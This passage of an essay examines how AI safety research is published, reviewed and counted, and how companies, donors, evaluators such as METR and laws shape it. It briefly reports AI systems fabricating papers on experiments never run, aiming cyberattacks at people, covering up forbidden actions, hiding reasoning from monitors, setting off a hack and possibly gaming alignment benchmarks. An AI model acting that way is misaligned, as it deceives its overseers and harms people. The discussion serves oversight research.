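Some evidence supports parts of this story. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human selectors were more likely to choose proposals that humans had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. These human selectors seem to have liked novelty more than the evaluators in the medical competition did, so the penalty for new ideas is probably not universal.

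The model is perhaps most useful for showing what happens when papers take less time to produce. If authors can write two papers designed for acceptance in the time that one exploratory paper takes, their payoff doubles to 0.70, against 0.45 for exploratory work, even when every reviewer is careful. Better reviewing alone then can't make exploratory work the better choice. The student with three quick benchmark papers is in the same position.

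### What each remedy would change

Some remedies are meant to raise the reward for work that reviewers now undervalue. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to accept papers whose main contribution is to show that earlier work was wrong or misleading. At present such criticism often ends up on social media or goes unpublished. They describe a researcher who discovered that a new training method had looked good only because its inventors had set up the standard method badly. He didn't write a paper because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Another critique passed peer review at the online journal Distill, but it has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

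In the proposed track, reviewers would follow rules written for critiques, and the researchers being criticised could take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, because hardly anyone has studied the subject. NeurIPS has since partly met the proposal with its 2026 track for studies that check whether published results hold up. Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed a broader track, because a reproducible result can still support a misleading story.

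A refutations track would help the student if the safety method failed, but would do little if the method held up, because there would be nothing to refute. It might even add to the imbalance that worries Zhang, by giving researchers another place to publish work that breaks something but not work that protects something.

The contribution types in the NeurIPS 2026 call for papers change the standard for judging a paper but not the venue. A label such as "negative result" should make it harder for a reviewer to reject the student's study for failing to set a record. This effect would be fairly easy to check if the conference published acceptance rates for each type along with reviewers' scores.

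Registered reports would suit the student better. Some journals already use this system, in which reviewers judge the question and the method before anyone knows the result, and the journal promises to publish if the author carries out the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest a version for conferences. The student would get the same credit whether the safety method worked or failed, and would have no reason to stop at the first dramatic failure. Registered reports work less well for theory and open-ended exploration, where researchers can't plan everything in advance.

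Other remedies aim to change how reviewers behave. In the main example from Liu and colleagues, authors return to exploratory work if an institution pays for careful checks of more than three-quarters of submissions, whatever the other reviewers do. Rewarding careful reviewing has a similar effect, and the reward can end once the new habits support each other. The Alignment Journal pays reviewers, which changes this incentive, though on a very small scale.

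All these remedies improve a finished paper's chances of acceptance, but none makes a slow study faster. The student's example suggests that speed is the bigger problem. Even if the study were certain to be accepted, it would bring 1 acceptance against an expected 0.9 for the benchmark papers, which is not a strong reason to take it on.

Remedies aimed at jobs and grants go further. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, examined one such remedy, awarding grants at random among proposals that pass a quality check. A long list of publications then helps an applicant much less. Hiring committees could get a similar effect by asking for a candidate's best paper and ignoring the rest. Under that rule, the student would have a 66% chance of at least one acceptance from three benchmark papers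 and a 40% chance from the slow study, so the benchmark papers would still be the better choice. If a conference also doubled the slow study's chances, to 80%, that would reverse.

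## How much safety and ethics research the conferences accept

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counts the safety and ethics papers among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three small ones cover ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

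### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify its main focus as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. The definitions of ethics and safety were close to those given earlier, and safety explicitly included research on how highly capable models work internally. Reliability covered robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrower systems, and general machine learning covered everything else.

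Many papers fall near a boundary, so the model also had rules for common cases. Social bias in a chatbot usually counts as ethics. An attack on an image classifier counts as reliability, but an attack on a language model counts as safety. Research on how models represent things internally counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model.

In this first pass the model kept all uncertain cases, which left 8,374 candidates. A related model then screened those abstracts again with longer instructions and removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a minor topic. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

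To check the labels, Silva and Oduro repeated both steps on samples with a model from another developer. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time in the first step, which decided which papers to keep, and 85% of the time in the second. Most candidates pass the second step, so even careless labels would often match by chance. After a correction for this, the agreement score for that step was only 0.46. One author then reviewed 131 labels on which the models differed and chose the original label in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and both models may have made some of the same mistakes.

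These errors are unlikely to have created a thirteenfold rise. Conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, but their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7% because the conferences were also growing. Safety led by only 69 papers overall in 2025, and a few labelling errors could reverse that. Its lead was much clearer at the seven machine learning and language conferences, where it had 1,255 papers to 836 for ethics. About 97% of safety conference papers appear there, while about a third of ethics papers appear at the three ethics conferences.

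### What the accepted safety papers contain

Interpretability makes up 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) 19%, and training models to behave as intended 18%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, controlling untrusted models, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though interpretability may eventually help with all of these.

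Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025. It went from about six papers to about eight, while the rest of safety research grew much faster. Silva and Oduro write that the group almost disappeared, which is true only of its share.

The two fields also rely on different evidence. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
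|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Automated metrics are scores that a program can calculate without human input. Their dominance fits the theory that publication pressure draws effort toward whatever is easy to measure. However, Silva and Oduro did not classify the methods of ordinary machine learning papers, so safety papers may rely on these metrics no more than other papers at the same conferences. Ethics papers probably differ partly because ethics conferences are more accepting of interviews and audits.

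### Whose harms are left out

11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Much of the gap comes from the coding rules. Ethics papers are by definition about harm to people. For safety papers, a reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would be coded as mentioning no harm to people.

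Silva and Oduro focus mainly on anti-Black racism. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, safety researchers reserve the word "catastrophe" for dangers that would affect him and classify harm to Black communities as "bias". They reject severity as the explanation because they consider the consequences of anti-Black racism catastrophic too.

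The researchers wrote down in advance what would count against this argument, such as research on race spreading through the machine learning conferences as safety research grew, which did not happen. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 1.8% of ethics papers named them, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would have done so.

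A safety researcher could reply that the definition was always meant to cover catastrophic risk, and that a field may specialise. Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition because frontier companies use something like it to decide which dangers require action. They concede that race is absent from safety research partly because of how they defined safety. If a paper on racial bias in chatbots normally counts as ethics, finding few such papers under safety is weak evidence of what safety researchers care about.

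They therefore also examined wording separately from the class labels. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms. That is better evidence of a divide, though a researcher may choose the word "bias" because it is more precise, not because the harm seems minor.

The reply about specialisation is weakest when safety measures themselves cause harm. Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could miss these faults, whatever their view of catastrophic risk.

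### Why another count is twice as high

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a much larger share of safety papers but much slower growth, from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. They searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences for words related to safety, including fairness, toxicity, crime and misinformation. There were too many results to check by hand, so they used fairly specific search terms and treated the totals as a guide to trends.

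In other words, their "safety" includes a lot of what Silva and Oduro call ethics. Adding Silva and Oduro's two classes together removes most of the disagreement:

| Count | What it includes | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Safety only | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety and ethics | 5.1% in 2020, 12.4% in 2025 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Words about safety, fairness, toxicity and misinformation | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |

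The choice of conferences matters less. Silva and Oduro's combined figure for 2025 falls from 12.4% to 10.6% without the three ethics conferences, which Chalkidis and Søgaard left out of their main count.

Both counts come to about 12%, but this is partly luck, because they include different papers. Privacy and interpretability are among the largest subjects in Silva and Oduro's collection, but Chalkidis and Søgaard list no search words for either. Chalkidis and Søgaard also count papers on whether models get facts right, many of which Silva and Oduro would class as reliability.

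Two groups that used language models to sort papers disagreed about which ones counted as safety research. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified papers from many of the same conferences as Silva and Oduro, but used a broader definition of safety that included robustness. Silva and Oduro compared the labels on 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. Their labels matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. They classified most of the other papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety under reliability or general machine learning.

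Someone can therefore make conferences seem to neglect safety more or less by choosing a narrower or broader definition. The narrow count is better for questions about misalignment and loss of control, but 6.4% does not mean that one paper in sixteen studies a possible catastrophe.

### How often the two communities work together

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences and labelled each one by its vocabulary. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. They then linked every pair of co-authors, leaving out people with a single paper.

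They report that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. They also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

The two communities seem to be separate, but Roytburg and Miller's description of a deep "schism" is too strong for some of their results. By Roytburg and Miller's own labels, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. About 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, slightly less than the share for pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between them.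 But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration is a general feature of co-authorship.

Safety and ethics researchers have enough in common to collaborate more. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers from both fields, found substantial overlap in their concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A joint paper on filters that fail speakers of African American English, for example, would be useful to both.

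### Could reviewers have caused the growth?

Reviewers can raise a subject's share of accepted papers by accepting more of the submissions on it, but only up to a limit. If conferences accepted a quarter of safety submissions in 2020, accepting all of them would have raised safety's share from 0.5% to about 2%. If safety's share of submissions had stayed the same, conferences could only have reached 6.4% by accepting fewer than one safety paper in twelve in 2020 and nearly all of them in 2025. That is very hard to believe, so most of the growth must have come from people submitting more safety papers.

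Reviewers may still have contributed indirectly, if researchers moved into safety because they expected a good reception. Counts of accepted papers can't show whether this happened. A 6% share of accepted papers would mean that reviewers favour safety if it makes up 4% of submissions, but penalise it if it makes up 10%, assuming the papers are equally good.

ICLR is the best source of data on acceptance rates because it publishes rejected papers and their reviews on OpenReview. NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to make a rejected paper public, and few do. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) found public records for 4,562 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2024 but only 268 rejected ones.

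Xu and colleagues analysed 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18% for papers on recognition to 46% for papers on radiance fields, a technique for building three-dimensional scenes from images. Papers with the same average score also had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. In 2026, among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, acceptance rates for two topics typically differed by six percentage points. This doesn't prove unfairness, since reviewers may be harsher in some areas than in others, and area chairs may correct for it.

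They give no separate rate for safety, but they report that "societal considerations", a category ICLR used in 2024, was among the three most disadvantaged. They warn that the labels may have been ambiguous. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) puts the category's acceptance rate at 30%.

An acceptance rate of 30% could be ordinary if withdrawn papers are counted, but low if they are excluded. ICLR accepted about 31% of its submissions in 2024, counting papers that authors withdrew after review as submissions. For 2026, ICLR (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 27.4%, but the same number of acceptances is 38.9% of the papers that reached a final decision.

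The category is also too broad to show the acceptance rate for safety papers alone. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) gives its full name as "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy" and counts 535 papers in it. If reviewers accepted 40% of the safety papers and 20% of an equal number of fairness papers, the combined rate would be 30%.

AI reviewers might accept more papers in this category than human reviewers do. *From Replication to Redesign* tested a system in which a GPT model ranked papers by comparing them in pairs, and the system would have accepted 51% of the papers in this category. But it would have accepted only 12% of learning theory papers, compared with 50% for human reviewers, which would be bad for theoretical safety work.

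Two other results suggest that reviewers may like some safety work. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped the submissions to ICLR 2020 by subject, and the group with the highest acceptance rate, 53%, covered attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. This fits Hendrycks's view that adversarial robustness was already popular, though the top group in any such ranking probably got there partly by luck. Xu and colleagues found that ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025, against 32.2% for the whole conference. By 2026 the advantage had halved, to 32.5% against 28.5%. Safety was growing quickly in the same years and may have had a similar advantage, but such an advantage may partly reflect new topics attracting stronger papers.

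ICLR's existing data would be enough for a better answer. Silva and Oduro's method needs only titles and abstracts, which are also available for ICLR's rejected papers. Someone could use it to classify every submission, calculate separate acceptance rates for safety and ethics, and compare papers with similar scores. This would still leave out researchers who never submitted a safety paper because they expected a rejection.

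### What else could explain it

The growth might mean that advocates like Hendrycks persuaded their peers. Surveys give this some support, but their timing weakens it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey sent in autumn 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 524 who replied, 68% thought safety should have higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The question had changed between the two surveys, and the 2019 version described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Of the 2019 respondents, 59% also wanted research institutions to discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it.

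The following year, safety made up 0.5% of accepted papers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, found that 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted safety research to be prioritised more, about the same share as in 2022. Most researchers who answered these surveys therefore supported safety research years before many of them published any. They could easily want more of it while leaving the work to others. Persuasion may have made reviewers more receptive, but it can't explain when the papers appeared.

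Opinion may have shifted again since then, as most of the growth came after 2023. *Expert Survey* (2025) is newer, but it asked specialists to rate 105 research areas by importance and tractability, so it doesn't show whether ordinary machine learning researchers have changed their minds.

Companies are another possible cause. Chalkidis and Søgaard compared conference papers with the documents that companies publish about their models and found similar priorities. Both often covered discrimination and factual errors, but rarely covered whether people lose skills or become addicted when they rely on chatbots. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow the industry's lead because it has the money, the computers and much of the talent. They also think regulation directs companies toward certain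 harms, and that academics under pressure to publish prefer problems with ready-made datasets.

They describe these explanations as largely their own perception, and the similarity between companies and conferences could have other causes. Both may avoid addiction because it is hard to study. Measuring it requires following people over many conversations, whereas a test for offensive output can run overnight.

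Donors concerned about AI risk have also paid for more safety research, but large grants and capable chatbots arrived at about the same time, so the total number of accepted papers can't be used to separate their effects. Checking which accepted papers acknowledge funding from these donors would be a start, although some of those researchers might have done the work without a grant.

Student interest is even harder to measure. About 87% of the authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as purely safety researchers had only one paper in the collection. Many could be students entering the field, but they could equally be established researchers trying a fashionable subject once or co-authors who helped with one experiment.

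Capable chatbots are probably the main reason for the growth in safety papers. The number of these papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when one would expect papers by people who changed subjects after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them, and chatbots gave researchers something easy to attack. By Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, papers on generative AI, which includes chatbots, rose from about 900 in 2022 to 9,000 in 2025, or from 15% of the total to 50%.

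The count of safety papers also rose because some researchers kept their old interests but switched to testing chatbots. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 moved from reliability research to safety research. This can't account for most of the rise, because red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up only a quarter of the safety papers.

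## How much of safety research the conferences can still reach

Counts of accepted papers leave out safety studies that are never submitted to a conference. OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020, but frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, now describe the risks of their newest systems mainly in reports they publish themselves.

Conference reviewers have the most influence over people who need acceptances to get a job or a grant. Researchers employed by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google need acceptances much less and have to satisfy their employer first. Nobody seems to have published a count of the safety papers these companies write, let alone of those they hold back, so the share of safety research beyond the conferences' reach is unknown.

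### What companies let their staff publish

OpenAI used to give its researchers a lot of freedom. Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that researchers could still do work without an obvious commercial use even as the business grew, though he thought this had probably changed. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online.

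A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because they saw little point in spending months on work the company might not let them publish. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

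Hecht and colleagues hoped that authors would change their plans because they expected hard questions from conference reviewers. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's staff changed their plans because of questions from colleagues protecting the company's image.

A conference can't correct for companies' choices about which studies to start and which to release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's researchers finish 50 studies with reassuring results and 50 with worrying ones, and the company approves 80% of the reassuring studies and 40% of the worrying ones for publication. The public sees 40 reassuring studies and 20 worrying ones. If researchers then start only half as many studies that might turn out badly, the public sees 40 and 10, so 80% of the published work is reassuring. A conference that accepted a quarter of each kind would leave that percentage unchanged, however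 careful its reviewers were.

The evidence that OpenAI's process tilts this way comes from one or two anonymous people and includes no clearance figures. Companies do publish some bad news. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

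Companies also have reasons for secrecy besides their image. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of that work, defended heavy redactions to an outside report on how fast the company's AI is improving. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

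That is a serious argument, and the Partnership on AI made a similar one when it proposed a panel to vet dangerous papers. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

Staff may also worry about what they can discuss privately. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information (CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

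### Changing direction without a conference

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on the long-term goal of explaining neural networks completely. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons were problems with the company's own models and other developers'. AI systems had aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Claude Mythos 5.2, a new Anthropic model, was also much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. In another case of a company publishing bad news, OpenAI had reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder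 to monitor than its predecessor's.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they thought more directly important for making advanced AI go well. They posted it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

These decisions concern interpretability, which Silva and Oduro found to be the largest subject in conference safety research. If academics are following the companies, their papers should soon shift from explaining whole models toward catching bad behaviour. Researchers could check this by comparing interpretability abstracts from before and after December 2025. A shift would not prove that academics had copied the companies, since academics read about the same incidents and might draw the same conclusions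 on their own.

Some of this research also develops without going through a conference. In 2026, Anthropic's team introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, on its own website. Other people could therefore build on it before a conference would have finished reviewing it. Later that year, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages measurements, some of them noisy, from many positions in a text. The new version groups the measurements and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also incorporates the R-lens, another improvement, which had appeared on LessWrong.

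Managers at an AI company can reassign staff to safety work, but a conference has to wait for authors to respond to what it rewards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Some of those projects concern computer security and monitoring, so this doesn't mean 100 more people are writing safety papers.

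Donors have a similar influence over researchers who depend on grants. Coefficient Giving's $205 million went to non-profits, universities and individual researchers, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

That money would pay for between 1,000 and 4,100 papers at the $50,000 to $200,000 per paper that the Alignment Journal's founders estimated. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted 1,862 safety papers in 2024 and 2025. Grants also pay for things other than papers, so this only compares scale, but a single donor could plausibly have funded much of the field's output. Researchers have few other funders to turn to, since American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment.

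### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

Companies sometimes ask outside experts to check their claims, which is another form of peer review. The August 2026 report that disclosed the faulty safeguard was a 186-page argument that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe. It raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered the right threats. In one section, Claude, the family of models being assessed, reviews the assessment.

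Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They examined the section's argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

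Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

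A conference reviewer could have criticised the public argument but could not have seen those examples. The reviewers' reason for agreeing also matters for the next model. If the current models are safe because their capabilities are limited, a more capable one would need a new argument.

In peer-review terms, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but rejected much of the support for it. A conference could have refused to publish the report until Anthropic fixed the problem, but Anthropic had already published it two months earlier.

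METR's criticism has led to revisions before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways METR had anticipated. This resembles an academic journal's "revise and resubmit", except that readers can see both versions of the review.

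Anthropic announced deeper access for METR before the October review came out, so the review's publication can't have prompted the change. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

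For a separate review in November, which had begun before that arrangement, Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. With this greater access, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then.

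### When the company picks its reviewers

Unlike conference authors, who don't choose their reviewers and can't stop them from submitting a harsh review, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published.

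Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Evaluators who need a company's invitation can face a less obvious pressure over what they publish. This happened after AI agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they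 also said that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in writing, editing and redacting the report. Conference reviewers don't have this worry, because authors will keep submitting papers however critical the reviews are.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that professional rules would stop an accountant from auditing a company under similar conditions.

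METR takes donations instead of payment for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on companies for access to their models. Conference reviewing has conflicts too, since many reviewers work for AI companies, but a conference has thousands of other reviewers and can't lose access to a paper by criticising it. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges rightly says, but while it has access it can tell the public things that Anthropic has not, as it did about the company's monitoring.

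### Four ways to influence the research

Illinois will take away some companies' choice about whether to have an outside review. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legal requirements of this kind reach different people from the ones reviewers or donors can influence:

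| Lever | Whom it reaches | How fast it acts | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Researchers and groups that need grants | From the next grant, before the work begins | Applicants, mostly by finding another donor |
| Company policy | The company's own staff | As soon as managers decide | Staff and directors; outsiders only through public pressure |
| Law (Illinois audits) | Large frontier developers | About a year and a half from signature to the first audit year | Companies in court; voters and lobbyists through legislators |
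| Conference review | Anyone who submits a paper | Under five months for one paper, probably years for a field | Authors in their replies; other researchers in later papers |

Company policy is the fastest of these and the hardest for outsiders to contest. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could change its main safety policy at any time. In the policy, Anthropic said only that it would "work towards" seeking comprehensive public review of its risk reports.

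The Illinois audits are slower, but a company can't decide to skip them. Congress could still weaken state laws like this one. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz cites in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that Anthropic had shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that this "could have been handled better" but defended the company's overall record on regulation. His proposals include mandatory independent testing, with regulators able to block a model's training or release.

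Rules may also achieve little inside a company that doesn't take them seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he called for attention to culture as well as laws.

Conference review is still useful alongside these other ways of influencing safety research, because each works better when people agree on what counts as good evidence. Donors need to know which projects succeeded, and auditors need to tell sound safety arguments from weak ones.

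### What conferences can still do

Researchers have not reached that agreement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" companies is premature, since nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop from judgements whose evidence the public can't see.

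Conferences could handle research on measurement methods fairly well. One group proposes a measurement, another shows how a model could cheat on it, and both publish enough detail for a third to try again. Slow review harms this work less than it harms findings about a single model, because a good method stays useful after the developer replaces the model. NeurIPS's published reviews also show readers what objections the authors had to answer.

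Conferences also give outsiders a way to contest what companies publish. Anthropic's team released the code for its improved lens, along with a demonstration on Qwen, a model from another developer. A doctoral student could test whether the tool's readings are right and submit the result to NeurIPS without asking Anthropic, but could not check the examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. Outsiders can therefore challenge a company's methods much more easily than its claims about its own unreleased models.

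The other long-term influence is training. Companies recruit at conferences, and researchers who have spent years answering reviewers' questions about baselines and controls probably keep some of the habits they learned after they are hired. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

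Conferences also have competition in shaping new researchers. Applications to MATS, a donor-funded programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Its graduates can enter the field without completing a doctorate. Students who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. Conferences will therefore influence many of the people who join frontier companies in the 2030s, but too late to have much effect on the models those companies are training now.
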